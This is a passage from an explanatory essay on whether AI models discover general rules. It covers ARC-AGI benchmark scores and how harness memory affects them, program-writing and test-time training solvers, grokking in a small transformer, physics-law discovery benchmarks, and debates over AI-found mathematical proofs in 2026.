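| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

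Most figures from July onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives the best score in each GPT family and doesn't separate the two harnesses. The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable 5.2's 97.7% must come from another harness, presumably an adapter.

The leading models now score almost the same on the two puzzle tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but the games in ARC-AGI-3 still distinguish weaker models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and differ by about two points on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Different harnesses may explain part of this gap. Even so, a model can evidently be very good at finding a rule in a few finished examples but do very badly when it has to find one by experiment.

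ARC Prize also runs a contest on Kaggle, in which software must solve the hidden puzzles offline on limited hardware. The results of 4 December 2026 show a similar jump. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%.

### When more thinking costs less

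ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the GPT-6 family, on ARC-AGI-3 at several effort settings. Higher settings let it reason longer before each move.

| Effort | Standard harness: score | Standard harness: total cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
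| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the standard harness, raising Astra's effort from medium to maximum added 24 points and cut the bill by 46%. Longer thinking normally costs more, but Astra needed fewer actions at maximum effort, so the harness called the model fewer times. The savings from fewer moves are even larger if each call includes the record of all earlier moves. The model would then read 19,900 past moves in total over a 200-move game, compared with 4,950 over a 100-move game.

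The gain in score is harder to interpret, because the test also rewards using fewer actions. A player that completed every level at both settings would score 38.6% if it took 1.61 times as many actions as the typical person, and 62.7% if it took 1.26 times as many. A 22% cut in actions could therefore produce the whole improvement without the player finding any more rules. Astra may also have completed levels at maximum effort that it had failed at medium, and the total score doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

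Each step up in effort also added less than the one before, with gains of 16, then 4.5, then 3.4 points. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* notes that gains from longer thinking tend to level off on these tests.

### What the model remembers between moves

With OpenAI's adapter, Astra scored at least 98% at every setting in the table. The harnesses differ in what they keep from one move to the next.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of its moves with brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Suppose the model concludes on its fifth move that a gate opens only when the player approaches from the left, but writes only "moved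 right" in its note. On its sixth move, it can see that the gate is open but has to work out again why it opened.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the private chain of thought in the conversation, so the model can read its earlier plans and conclusions. Compaction summarises the conversation when it gets too long, instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Because OpenAI reported one score for both settings together, it's unclear how much each contributed.

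The adapter that ARC Prize used for Astra works the same way. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra used 49% fewer tokens and finished 3.66 times faster with the adapter, on the combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses.

Memory and longer thinking therefore seem partly interchangeable here. Longer thinking helped a lot when Astra had to reconstruct its ideas at every move, but made no clear difference when it could keep them. In the latter case, though, scores were so close to 100% that there was little room for improvement.

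Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because there should be little private reasoning to carry over at that setting. Constantin takes the result to mean that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra may have benefited from a fuller history of the game, or it may have planned in its visible replies.

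### Which harness measures the model?

OpenAI argues that its settings match how it trains its models and how customers use them. ARC Prize prefers a standard set-up without company-specific settings, so that all models are tested under the same conditions. According to the technology news site The Decoder, one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had, which would have made the conditions less equal.

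The adapter seems the better test of whether a model can find hidden rules. A person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, and wiping her memory after every move would be a poor way to measure her ability to learn. The adapter also contains no information about the games, unlike the harness from the previous section, which suited only some of them.

The standard harness also tests metacognitive control, because it lets the model carry forward notes and the model has to judge which of its conclusions it will need later. The leading models differ much more in this than in their scores with the adapter. Without the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra loses 30 points, Gemini 4 Argon loses 48 and Fable 5.2 loses about 17. Some of these differences may instead come from how each company trained its model to use its own reasoning.

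The worst choice is to compare a score from one setup with a score from the other. Constantin points out that many reports, including one by her own publication, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Her headline, that the score came from the harness and not the model, goes too far the other way. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same kind of help in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games.

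### Writing the rule as a program

Many of the best solvers have a language model express the rule as a computer program. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry in which several agents work separately on the same puzzle. Each writes and tests a program that turns input grids into output grids. A refiner agent then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. The entry scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

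This loop avoids the main weakness of self-correction, because running a program shows whether it reproduces the example grids. ARC Prize (2025) called such methods refinement loops and expected them to drive progress in 2026. These methods still can't distinguish between two rules that fit every example, such as "keep the blue shape" and "keep the largest shape" in the previous section's puzzle.

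In the games, a program can represent how the whole environment works. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, in which the model first decides what the coloured cells represent, such as which cells form one object and which of its properties matter. The model then writes a program that predicts how each action changes those objects. Schema compares the predictions with the record of earlier moves, and the model revises the program when they don't match. Once the program works, the model can test plans in it without using any actions in the game.

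Schema scored 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13% on the same games in the official harness. Schema's scores are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran any game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or a higher effort setting, and kept the better result.

Similar systems have done as well for less money. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Retrodict, which scored 99.9% on the public games for $654. Its agent may use new moves on a proposed rule only if the rule explains the moves already recorded. *Memento 3* (2026) describes another system, which cleared all 25 public games in 7,518 actions, including those in failed attempts. That is fewer than the human baseline of 17,135 and far fewer than trying everything would have taken.

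The public games are a weak test of these harnesses because the harnesses' designers could study the games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its tools may have adapted to those games indirectly and calls the private set the decisive test. It also reports that its agent could build useful models of a game but was unreliable at exploring, comparing alternatives and using those models.

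### Training on the puzzle itself

In test-time training, the solver adjusts the model's weights for each new puzzle. The system in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) makes altered copies of a puzzle's examples, trains on them briefly, and generates about 180 candidate answers.

It chooses among the candidates using symmetry. Rotating every grid in a puzzle by 90 degrees gives another valid puzzle, whose answer is the original answer rotated by 90 degrees. A candidate to which the model assigns a high probability in every orientation is therefore a safer choice than one that scores well in only one. This check resembles output consistency and has the same weakness. The rule "keep the blue shape" is unaffected by rotation, so a model that has wrongly settled on it will still look consistent.

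In test-time training, a model practises on a puzzle's own examples before answering it, which makes learning a rule hard to separate from applying one. This is fair under Chollet's definition because those examples provide very little experience. The model gets more of its experience from earlier training. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles to reach 24%.

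### Keeping track of what is confirmed

Frieder's agents for ARC-AGI-3 learn only through their text and files, without training on the games they play. An agent forms a hypothesis about a rule, tests it with a short series of actions, and records the outcome. Its files contain confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses, and reusable scripts, and they remain available after the earlier conversation no longer fits into the model's input. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model running on a single graphics card.

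A list of rejected hypotheses is useful because a wrong rule often still seems plausible after it fails a test. Without the list, an agent might test the same rule again each time it forgets the last test, and each test uses up actions.

The files are only as reliable as the agent's judgement about what to write in them. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examined one agent's notes and found a case in which it saw a bar on the screen, guessed that it had a limited number of moves, and recorded the guess under "confirmed mechanics". It treated the guess as fact from then on. In a single chain of thought, a later step might have questioned the guess, but here the failure of monitoring persisted because the notes marked the guess as already checked.

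The paper that won the contest's paper prize, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, takes a different approach. *Schema* (2026), a longer paper on the Schema harness, says the winning system keeps a complete, structured history that the agent can search with code. The agent can use this record to check a doubtful rule against what happened, and running scripts on it uses no moves.

GPT-6 Astra developed a more compact record. ARC Prize observed that it wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of a game and planning moves. In a made-up example of such shorthand, "K+D→open; G: LLRR" could mean that a key opens a door and that a guard moves two steps left and then two steps right. This line is much shorter than a series of 64 × 64 grids, and it still applies when the key and the door are in different places on the next level.

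Astra's notes are some of the better evidence for abstraction, because Astra wrote rules without being told to, whereas Schema makes its models write them. As with any stated rule, writing the rules down doesn't prove that Astra used them to choose its moves. A researcher could test this by changing one rule in the notes and checking whether Astra's moves follow the changed rule.

### How much scale does it take?

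The highest scores belong to very large models, but some tiny ones have done surprisingly well on the puzzles. ARC Prize gave its top paper award in 2025 to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters (weights) and improves its answer over repeated passes. It solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, with 76,000 parameters and no pre-training, solved 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model solved 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

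Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* introduces AlexNot, a system that solves puzzles without a neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples, meaning a short one that makes few errors. For example, a program that lists the colour of every output cell makes no errors but is very long, while "keep the largest shape" reproduces the same grids and is much shorter. The search is modelled on evolution. It starts with many candidate programs, varies the promising ones and keeps the best. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on core knowledge such as counting and movement, guide the search.

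AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. The 2025 contest winner, NVARC, cost about $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which suggests that the two solve partly different puzzles. They present AlexNot as evidence that explicit search can add something neural networks lack, not as a reason to abandon neural networks.

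These systems show that solving some unfamiliar puzzles requires neither a huge model nor knowledge of the internet, but they don't show that scale is unimportant. The early small models scored more than four fifths lower on ARC-AGI-2, where several rules interact, than on ARC-AGI-1, while the largest models now score only a few points lower. AlexNot's designers also did a good deal of the abstraction themselves by deciding in advance which concepts its detectors should recognise. Vakde notes that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so a small model can learn the necessary concepts from ARC itself.

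In the contest results of December 2026, Chen's 91.25% came from limited hardware, but the limit applied only to computation during the test. Frieder's entry uses a language model with 176 billion parameters that someone else had trained at great expense. Frieder credits the result to many design, inference and training choices together, none of them sufficient alone. The clearest recent evidence against the need for scale is a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that Faisal reports scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The best entries scored more than twice as high.

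### Abstraction, search or preparation?

When models beat ARC-AGI-1 in late 2025, The Decoder described it as one more benchmark that AI companies had overcome through optimisation. Preparation certainly helped, since o3 and later models had been trained on ARC material. Inkling 2 Small scored far lower on the games than on the puzzles, which could be because it had practised the puzzle format. A model that reasons well but can't explore or keep track of a long game would show the same drop.

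Preparation alone can't explain Astra's results on the hidden games. Its weights and any earlier practice on similar games were the same with both harnesses, but at maximum effort it scored about 36 points more with the one that retained its reasoning. Most of that gain must depend on what it worked out while playing, because a model that had simply recognised each game from its training would have had much less use for the memory.

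Search is a less clear-cut alternative, because finding a rule always involves searching through possible rules. A person solving a puzzle also tries out ideas and drops most of them. The important differences are how many candidates the solver has to test and what it searches through. A system that generates 180 answers and ranks them may never represent the rule. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 can't rely on trying actions at random, and it has to work out how the game behaves before it can search for a plan in its own model of the game.

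Using data up to February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues found that every approach lost half to two thirds of its score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which they saw as a fundamental limit. The best models have since almost closed that gap, so if there was a limit, it wasn't fundamental. Given the newer results, these models probably do find unfamiliar rules, at least in small, predictable worlds designed to be solvable. How general those rules are is less certain. Beger and colleagues found that after solving a puzzle with a rule, models often failed to use the rule in new ways, but they tested models from early 2026, mostly at low effort.

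Researchers could apply a stricter test to solvers that write programs. They could run an agent's program on situations that never came up in play, such as a guard meeting a locked door, and compare its predictions with the real game. A program that had only fitted the recorded moves, without capturing the rule, would get these situations wrong.

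## Can models discover general principles outside puzzles?

Every ARC puzzle has a rule because a person designed it with one. Outside puzzles, a scientist with a table of measurements doesn't know whether a simple law explains them, and a mathematician may spend years trying to prove a statement that is false. "Discovery" by AI in these settings can mean that a network develops a general rule in its weights during training, that a language model infers a law from data and writes it down, or that a model contributes a new idea to mathematics or science. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

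### A network that learned to add on a clock

The best-understood case of a rule forming during training comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the networks behind chatbots, to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 71 hours after 55 o'clock is 13 o'clock, because 55 + 71 = 126 and 126 − 113 = 13. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network was trained only on pairs of numbers and their answers, and was never given the rules of addition or the fact that the numbers wrap around.

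The model soon memorised every training example but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. Much later in training, its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

By then the network was computing the answer with rotations, a method that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also describes. It turns each number into an angle, as if moving the hand of the clock, and combines the two rotations using trigonometric identities. It then gives every candidate answer $c$ a score that amounts to

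$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers and $k$ runs over a few whole numbers, called key frequencies. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer scores highest. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, since the hand simply passes the top of the clock.

One frequency would work poorly. With $k=1$, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998, almost a tie. With $k=50$, the next number scores −0.94, so combining a few frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

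Nanda and colleagues then checked earlier stages of training. They measured the network's errors with only the key frequencies kept, and again with only those frequencies removed. Both measures changed steadily well before accuracy on new pairs jumped, so the network was already forming the rule before its test scores improved.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a later explanation in which a memorising circuit and a general one compete. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the general circuit because it can produce the same answers with smaller weights. The explanation predicted that a network that had learned the general rule would go back to memorising if trained further on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this.

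This is unusually strong evidence that the network learned a rule, because researchers could read the method from the weights instead of guessing it from the answers. But the achievement is narrow. The network needed thousands of examples, and because it treats the 113 numbers as separate symbols, it can't add on a clock with 114 hours, which a person who understood the 113-hour clock could do.

### Good orbits, wrong forces

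In modular addition the general rule was also the cheapest way to get the answers right. Often it isn't. Kepler could describe the paths of the planets without knowing what kept them there. Newton's law of gravity,

$$F=\frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

gives the force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$, with $G$ a constant, and it covers tides and falling apples too.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained on orbits had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation. Their transformer, trained on simulated solar systems, predicted the planets' paths very accurately. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of new data) to predict the forces on the planets. A network that already represented orbits in terms of masses and distances should have needed little of this extra training. But the transformer's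 force predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them wasn't Newton's and changed with the sample of solar systems.

The force test belongs to a more general method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. They repeatedly fit the network to small artificial datasets, each consistent with the supposed theory, and study how it extrapolates. Suppose two planets arrive by different routes at the same position and velocity, with the same masses around them. In Newton's mechanics, their past routes don't affect how they move next. A network that uses Newton's mechanics should therefore treat the two planets alike in any new task about their motion. If it doesn't, it is relying on something else.

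The network may still contain information about forces that fine-tuning failed to bring out. Three successive positions are enough to estimate a planet's acceleration, and a network that predicts the next position well probably computes something related to it. The probe tests whether a network readily uses information when it learns a new task, which is a stricter requirement than having that information somewhere in its activations.

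*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply by Ziming Liu, Sophia Sanborn and colleagues, attributes the failure to how the network was set up. They had a transformer predict positions as continuous numbers instead of tokens, and added noise to the earlier positions during training. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the forces.

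That last change gives the network part of the answer by assuming that the future depends on the present state and not on a long history, as in Newton's mechanics. But this assumption is very general, and nobody gave the network the inverse-square law. The two studies are compatible because a network that sees a long stretch of orbit can predict well by continuing the curve, and doesn't need to learn the force unless that history is removed. Accurate prediction alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has found the law.

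### Laws of physics that nobody has published

Asking a chatbot for the law of gravity tests only its memory, so NewtonBench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the laws. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each with an altered version of a familiar law whose units still work out. The model chooses experiments in a simulation, sees the results and has to state the hidden equation. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), each area has 27 combinations of three versions of the law, three levels of difficulty for the equation and three levels of complexity for the system around it. At the simplest of these system levels the law stands alone, while at the other two the model sees it only through a system that also involves other, known equations.

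Here is an invented example. Suppose gravity in the simulated world weakens with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2:

| Distance | Ordinary law | Altered law | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.826 | 0.867 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 |

A model that measures only at distances near 1 will find that Newton's law fits to within 5%. If the measurements have errors of that size, the model can't distinguish the two laws by reasoning further, but it could with one measurement at a distance of 100, if the instrument can detect so weak a force. Choosing that experiment requires the model to suspect that its first formula might be wrong.

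Zheng and colleagues found that the leading models of 2025 could discover laws, but not robustly. Their success fell steeply as the surrounding system became more complex, and even slightly noisy measurements reduced it a lot. Surprisingly, giving the stronger models a way to run code could make them do worse, because they switched too early from exploring to fitting and settled for a formula that was good enough. That looks like a failure of metacognitive control as much as of abstraction, because the models stopped when a formula fit closely instead of trying an experiment that could disprove it.

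Models have improved a lot since then, so these findings may be out of date. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* ran newer models on all 324 tasks, but without noise, so it doesn't show whether noise is still such a problem.

How to grade a discovery is a question in itself. That study uses two measures. For symbolic accuracy, Gemini 4 Argon judges whether the submitted equation is mathematically equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants. The other measure is the size of the prediction errors on $N=5{,}000$ new inputs,

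$$\mathrm{RMSLE}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\log(\hat y_i+1)-\log(y_i+1)\bigr]^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted value and $y_i$ the true one. Only symbolic accuracy tests whether the model found the law. The prediction error can be forgiving, and the added 1 makes it more so for small quantities. Predicting 1,000 when the truth is 100 gives an error of 2.29. Predicting 0.1 when the truth is 0.01 is also wrong by a factor of ten, but the error is only 0.09. In a world of weak forces, a bad law could score well.

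Requiring the exact equation also has a drawback, because a nearly right law gets no credit. The experiments in *Model Discovery Agent* instead score an agent's forecasts of what will happen under conditions it hasn't tried, which is closer to how scientists use a theory.

Newer benchmarks also move away from asking for a single equation. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) puts the model in a simulated room. One scene is a control with ordinary physics, three movable balls and a grey tile that does nothing. Fourteen others each change one physical law. The control is useful because it can reveal a model that reports a strange law when nothing is strange, a constant risk in science that never arises in ARC puzzles. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tests models on laws from both the real world and invented ones. If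 a model does much better on real laws than on equally complicated invented ones, it is probably remembering some of the real laws.

Even so, people wrote all these laws, and most are variations on textbook physics. A model can make a lot of progress by trying different exponents. It doesn't have to invent a new quantity, as physicists did with energy or entropy.

### What was new in the proofs of autumn 2026?

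Mathematics offers a harder test, because in autumn 2026 AI systems solved problems whose answers no designer had hidden. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that people prized problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they were fairly sure that solving them would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). These are two standards for a new idea, and the second is easier to meet.

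Take VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI proved with AI in November. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. Larger tables have many more terms, but a shortcut makes the determinant quick to compute. The theorem establishes that the permanent has no such shortcut. Anthropic's proof shows that for a table with $n$ rows, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

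$$2^{\varepsilon(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant $\varepsilon>0$. Any fixed power of $n$, such as $n^{10}$, equals 2 to some multiple of $\log n$, so this bound eventually overtakes them all.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow analysed the proof in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Researchers had developed geometric complexity theory to attack this problem with algebraic geometry and related tools, but Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. It adapts a theory by the mathematician Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. It proves one with a standard argument about rank, the number of independent rows in a table, and the other with diagonalisation, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. The proof thus takes an unexpected route using known methods. Fortnow sees no way to extend the technique to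 P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

Experts have given a similar verdict on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI proved in October. The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. All the zeros that matter lie in a strip, and the hypothesis is that they lie on its centre line. The weaker "quasi" version is only that they lie at least a fixed distance from the strip's edge. The proof needed no new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), although mathematicians had long expected that even the weaker version would require them. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It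 relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered.

This meets Tao's easier standard. The people who developed the techniques had not found the connection themselves, so it would be odd to dismiss it as unoriginal. The connection did build on their techniques, though. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers on an earlier AI result, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in geometry. He said the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he didn't think any human should get credit for the solution.

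The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is the more spectacular result but, for now, the less informative one. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November, having found it with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. Written in ordinary mathematical prose, it would apparently run to 60,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first gave a figure of over 250,000 pages but later admitted that this was a joke.

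Quanta Magazine reports that experts can't make sense of Alpöge's outline of the argument, and Williams writes that the proof's length and rough state make it impossible to say whether it contains ideas of wider use. The proof may contain a new kind of mathematics, or it may be a very long combination of old techniques. The checker can't show which, because it only follows steps. Mathematicians have begun trying to find out. On 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne speak on the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

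It is also unclear how much the model contributed to the discovery. Quanta Magazine notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. But Alpöge himself wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

### Solving and understanding

In September, before any of these proofs came out, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but object that AI companies treat this as the goal, while for mathematicians it is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights. Other people then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook. Solutions that arrive in bulk without a proper write-up skip that process.

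Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, illustrates the difference between solving and understanding with his attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He got stuck on cubes and started looking at the gaps between them. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. He then found the general rule that for $n$th powers, repeated differences end in the constant $1\times2\times\dots\times n$. He had failed to prove the theorem but had discovered a general principle, through a detour that a machine able to prove the theorem at once would not have needed.

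Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) presents two objections to the declaration. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind has an obvious interest in the matter but makes a serious argument. He points out that mathematicians have always used theorems they haven't fully digested, and that some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are too long for any one person to absorb. If celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, he argues, that is itself a discovery about the problems. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the point, but thinks it strange for universities to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it. He also questions the assumption that AI will become superb at proving theorems yet remain fundamentally limited in other ways.

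On whether models have new ideas, the medallists' point about proxies seems right. A solved problem used to be good evidence of insight partly because no person could get through 60,000 pages of argument without an insight, but a model might. The declaration doesn't deny that AI can have ideas, and even refers to "AI-conceived ideas" that need mathematicians to develop them. But evidence of insight now has to come from the content of a proof. One practical sign would be that people or other models use a technique from an AI proof to work on different problems. Fortnow writes in another post that learning techniques was the main reason to read proofs, and that he can no longer get excited about reading them.

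### Tests of invention

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, October 2026).

The date is well chosen because by 1911 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's law predicts, Einstein had proposed that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The missing step was to connect these ideas. On this description, Einstein met Tao's easier standard by taking that step, and a system that took it would have met the standard too. So anyone who considers general relativity a great new idea can't dismiss every AI proof merely because it combined known ideas.

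The test would be hard to run fairly. A single misdated book or modern preface could leak the answer. The people running it would know the theory, so their questions might steer the system towards it. There is also far less text from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a failure might only mean that the model was weak. For example, in late 2025 Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch on historical text with fixed cutoffs, the earliest in 1913. The models are meant to let historians explore how people of the time wrote and thought, and they have 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If a model that small failed Hassabis's test, we might learn nothing about larger ones.

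The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Newly designed tasks have an advantage over tests based on old physics, because models can't have learned the answers from books. But if ARC-AGI-4 resembles the earlier versions, it will test whether a model can find principles that the designers already know and built into the tasks.
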